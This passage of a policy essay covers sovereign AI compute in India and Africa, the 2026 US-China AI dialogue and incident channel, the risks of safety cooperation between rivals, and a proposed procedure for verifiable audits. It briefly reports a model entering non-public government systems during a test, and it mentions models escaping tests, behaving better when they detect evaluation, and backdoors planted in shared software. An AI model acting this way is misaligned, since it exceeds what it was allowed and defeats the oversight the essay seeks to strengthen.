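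Merton was describing governments within democracies, and no world government exists to tax California for the benefit of Accra. Extending his argument across borders therefore takes a further moral step, which he did not take in the essay. That step is small for testing, because testing costs little. The sceptics' reply also does not cover visa bans or developers' lists of unsupported countries, which deliberately exclude people.

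### India's shared chips and Africa's first projects

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Part of the money subsidises a shared pool of chips in private companies' data centres. By late 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips, and start-ups, universities and public bodies could apply to rent them for an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip per hour. At that price, sixteen chips for four weeks would cost about $8,000, though the best chips cost more.

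The scheme has helped people build models. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. India has 11, more than any other country. Two of its projects, Sarvam and Param2, presented models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

None of the models these countries have trained from scratch is near the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. These countries' models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

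India has done less to test other countries' models. It announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, but the institute seems to have published nothing comparable to CAISI's evaluations. It could use the cheap chips to run such evaluations, at least on open-weight models, so the obstacle is more likely to be staff and priorities.

Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects that CNAS has recorded in sub-Saharan Africa, both in the first half of 2026. It is too early to judge their results. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have only one project, and some projects are not yet running.

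Some researchers hope that hosting data centres will also give poorer countries influence. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, discuss the idea that a state can govern AI through the computing power on its territory. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries in the global south could host important data centres because they generally have more and cheaper land, and that some already have sites large enough to train advanced models.

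Foreign ownership weakens the influence a country gains by hosting data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Wisdom, Price and colleagues, estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Those companies must also obey the US government, and if the host makes demands they dislike, they can build the next site elsewhere. Buying a "sovereign" service from an American company may not help much. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such services increase local control in some ways but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

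Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects CNAS counted in the first half of 2026. Its index sorts projects into infrastructure, models and data, and has no category for testing. A government could pay for about a thousand evaluations like the one costed earlier for the price of a $200 million data centre.

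## The US-China dialogue of 2026 and what rivals can safely share

Most governments can do little to check American and Chinese claims about AI. The two rivals are better able to check each other's claims, and in 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has explained how it would verify the other's warnings and assurances.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

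American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the governments planned further dialogues. No second round followed under President Biden, and neither government has explained why. The most likely reason is that each came with a complaint the other was unwilling to address. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

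President Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". By September the plan had become a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

American and Chinese trade negotiators met for eight hours in New York on 20 September, according to the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (*中美AI具体谈了什么？*, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later announced that the latest trade round had included the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism. Xi then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began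 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The two governments made the commitments in separate statements on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. Both promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange no later than November, and a channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and announced that the two leaders had chosen that term, but the Chinese statement used "AI".

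On 10 November Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports.

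There is no public sign that the exchange on testing methods took place. Neither government has named any testers who attended or published anything they agreed on. Officials may have discussed the subject privately, but outside evaluators cannot use or criticise what was said.

### What both governments have confirmed

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
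| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected to discuss it | Xi called for it in Shenzhen |
| Exchange on testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the September summary or Xinhua's Shenzhen report |
| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent reported an agreement after Shenzhen | Not in Xinhua's Shenzhen report |

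The last row got the most attention. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He may be right despite China's silence, because official summaries are short and Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to include weapons. But few people in Washington would treat such a pledge as settled if Beijing alone had reported it, and Bessent's report deserves the same caution.

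Bessent also described the pledge in more than one way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. A drone that picks out a truck and fires at it has made a military decision, but probably not a major one. The first wording would require a human to be involved, while the second might not. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

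Even the stricter wording may not achieve much. Wang retells a September CNN story about an American military analyst who had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

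Humans were involved throughout that operation, so a boarding would have been consistent with Bessent's pledge. The senior analyst prevented the boarding by checking what the chatbot had written, but a rule that only requires human involvement doesn't require that check.

### A warning line without a threshold

The incident channel is the most concrete measure both governments have confirmed. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public document named who would staff it, defined a reportable incident or set out what should happen after a warning. Neither government seems to have filled these gaps since. Bessent leads the talks for the United States, and Wang wrote in late September that China had not said who would answer.

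The threshold matters because AI incidents are common. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, security staff in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company's software and might have taken it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, as summarised by EconoTimes. He argues that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

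According to Wang, the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China did not want one side to define such a threat alone. If each government sets its own threshold, it can keep quiet about incidents that embarrass it, but if every intrusion counts, the serious warnings may get lost among trivial ones.

If an American official calls Beijing to warn that a model escaped from a test and that nobody ordered the intrusion, the warning is also a safety claim that Chinese officials can't check. A spy agency that had been caught would say the same thing. The channel would be more useful if the caller also had to send evidence, such as the model's activity log from the hours of the intrusion. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details to share with whom, and they consider this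 kind of work relatively safe.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Rivals have shared sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

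AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology itself. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint work on it could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human ratings, for example, makes them safer and also more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps you. This worries whichever country thinks it is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do need to know where their country's networks are weak.
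- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two countries write together.

They consider these risks in four areas of research. Infrastructure here means shared computers and software for safety research, and protocols are written procedures and good practices.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helping the rival more | Exposing other secrets | Openings for harm |
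| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Mostly avoidable | Possible, especially in inspections | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very little | Very little | Avoidable by choosing the subject | No direct openings, but countries may push rules that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Some, as the same tools help build AI | Less likely, as everyone can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
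| Evaluations | Little direct effect | Serious for dangerous abilities | Serious for cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

Verification is a good candidate for sharing between rivals because it confirms or refutes an existing claim. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a good verification method lets a rival check this without learning anything else. An evaluator who instead tries to find out what data the model was trained on might discover much more. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors whose resolution they have fixed in advance.

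Verification also creates security risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may see how the operator guards it, and someone could plant hidden flaws in the verification software. To make this harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing the software in the open and paying outsiders who find bugs. This would help, but an intelligence service that found a flaw might keep it for its own use instead of claiming the reward.

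Writing a testing protocol together looks safe because countries mostly record what they all already know, and none has to handle another's model. It is also safe because it requires so little of them. The United States and China could agree on an excellent testing procedure without either knowing whether the other followed it, so a protocol is much more valuable with some means of verification.

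The study deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so it can show which areas are least dangerous for joint work but not which would do the most good. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, which may affect what they count as sensitive. They give false or biased content as an example of something rivals could evaluate together without revealing secrets. Such work may keep secrets safe, but Beijing and Washington disagree about which claims about Taiwan are false, and CAISI's tests for Communist Party talking points would be a poor starting point for a joint project.

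### Why weapons tests are harder to share

To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it. The techniques for doing this also make the model more useful to people who want a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and was later built into some systems by their developers. A technique that raised scores on a virology test would also help testers, but it could be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted a weapon.

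A good test can also help a weapons programme. Its scientists could adjust a model and rerun the test to see whether the model had become more helpful, which would be hard to judge without a reliable measure. The questions themselves may contain secrets, since a realistic test of cyberattacks on a power grid could reveal how to attack the grid. If testers from both countries worked together on one model, each side would have to give the other privileged access to its systems.

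These problems don't rule out what Bessent proposed. The two countries could tell each other how many attempts they give a model, what they record and how they choose their graders. This would be closer to writing a protocol than to running a joint weapons test. They could also share much of what they know about testing in different languages. They would have to withhold the questions about pathogens and the prompts that worked best for those questions.

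### How much to attempt

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, favour parallel action, in which each country makes its own AI safer without waiting for a deal. Bucknall and colleagues would probably call this "coordination" if the two governments agreed on the goal. They use "collaboration" only for work that countries do together, such as a joint test.

Parallel action exposes no secrets and can continue when the governments are quarrelling about something else. It suits measures that are worth taking whatever the rival does. An American company that stops its model from helping criminals protects Americans even if no Chinese company follows. But if a company holds back a powerful model for six months of extra testing, a rival could use the time to catch up. A government that wanted its companies to wait would want to verify that the other country's companies were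 waiting too.

Scholars at Tsinghua University prefer narrow exchanges. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Washington makes a similar proposal in EconoTimes. He suggests that the United States and China begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. A narrow exchange would not settle much, but little would be lost if it failed.

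The Asia Society, an American organisation concerned with relations with Asia, says that people who know how to test AI models usually can't commit their governments, and the officials who can are seldom experts. The talks so far fit this description quite well, since they began among trade negotiators and a Treasury Secretary leads the American side. The advantage of using trade officials is that they meet often and their presidents listen to them. But if they run the talks, an agreement on testing could become one more thing to trade for tariff cuts, alongside the coal that China promised to buy in September, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

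Sceptics expect China to use the talks to gather intelligence or get relief from chip controls. If relief was the aim, China has had little success. According to Wang, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda in September. The new limits on renting chips abroad took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and China still came to the talks. Chinese officials who cared only about chips would have had good reason to walk out, though they may be patient.

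The worry about intelligence gathering is harder to answer, because American and Chinese officials would each learn something about the other side from any useful exchange. But a joint weapons test would reveal much more than agreeing on the definition of an incident, so this is mainly a reason to choose the subject carefully.

### Checking a test result without the model

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou announces that its closed model refused 9,800 of the 10,000 requests in a public test about fraud. American testers doubt this, and the company won't give them the weights. Bucknall and colleagues discuss "verifiable audits", whose reported results other people can confirm. They don't work out a full procedure, but existing techniques could be combined in this way:

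1. Before the test, the company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from it to the weights.
2. The company runs the test and publishes a fingerprint of the full record. The record includes every answer and the random numbers that the model used to choose its words.
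3. The Americans then pick 300 of the 10,000 requests at random. The company can no longer change the record to suit their choice.
4. The company loads the weights into a sealed computer that both countries have inspected, perhaps in Singapore, with no connection to the internet. The computer confirms that the weights match the fingerprint, answers the 300 requests again with the same random numbers, and releases only the answers.
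5. The company hands over its record of those 300 answers. Both sides check it against the second fingerprint, compare it with the new answers and grade them.

If the company had falsified 100 of its 10,000 results, enough to raise its score by one percentage point, the chance that the sample of 300 would miss all of them would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). If it had falsified 500, the chance would be about one in five million. The Americans would therefore very likely catch any falsification large enough to matter by repeating only 3 per cent of the test.

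The company would reveal very little. At 2,000 characters each, 300 answers take up about 600 kilobytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Even if someone had rigged the computer to hide pieces of the weights in the answers, less than a millionth of the weights would leak.

The computer is the weak point. A rigged machine could keep a copy of the weights for someone to collect later, so the company would want to take the storage home or watch someone destroy it. Chinese officials might distrust American chips, as their internet regulator did when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, and American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei's. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, which can change a model's answer, so the sealed computer would need the same type of chip the company used the first time.

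A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the shared computer. With this mathematical method, the company could prove that the fingerprinted weights produced a certain answer without showing anyone the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model, probably still too much to be practical for a frontier model.

Either method would show only that the company reported its result honestly. The company might have trained the model on the public questions, or the model might behave better when it detects a test. Customers might also be using a different version. Testers could check for this by sending some of the same requests to the public service, if the company allowed them an account.

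The last step is harder in a weapons test because the answers would have to stay secret. The sealed computer would have to grade them itself and release only the score, and the joint tests in ten languages showed that automated graders are often wrong. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes that also keep the test questions private, but a company that can't see the questions may reasonably ask whether they were fair. The two countries could first try the procedure on fraud tests, where both can read every question and answer. That would let them find out whether they trust the computer before using it for tests involving pathogens.
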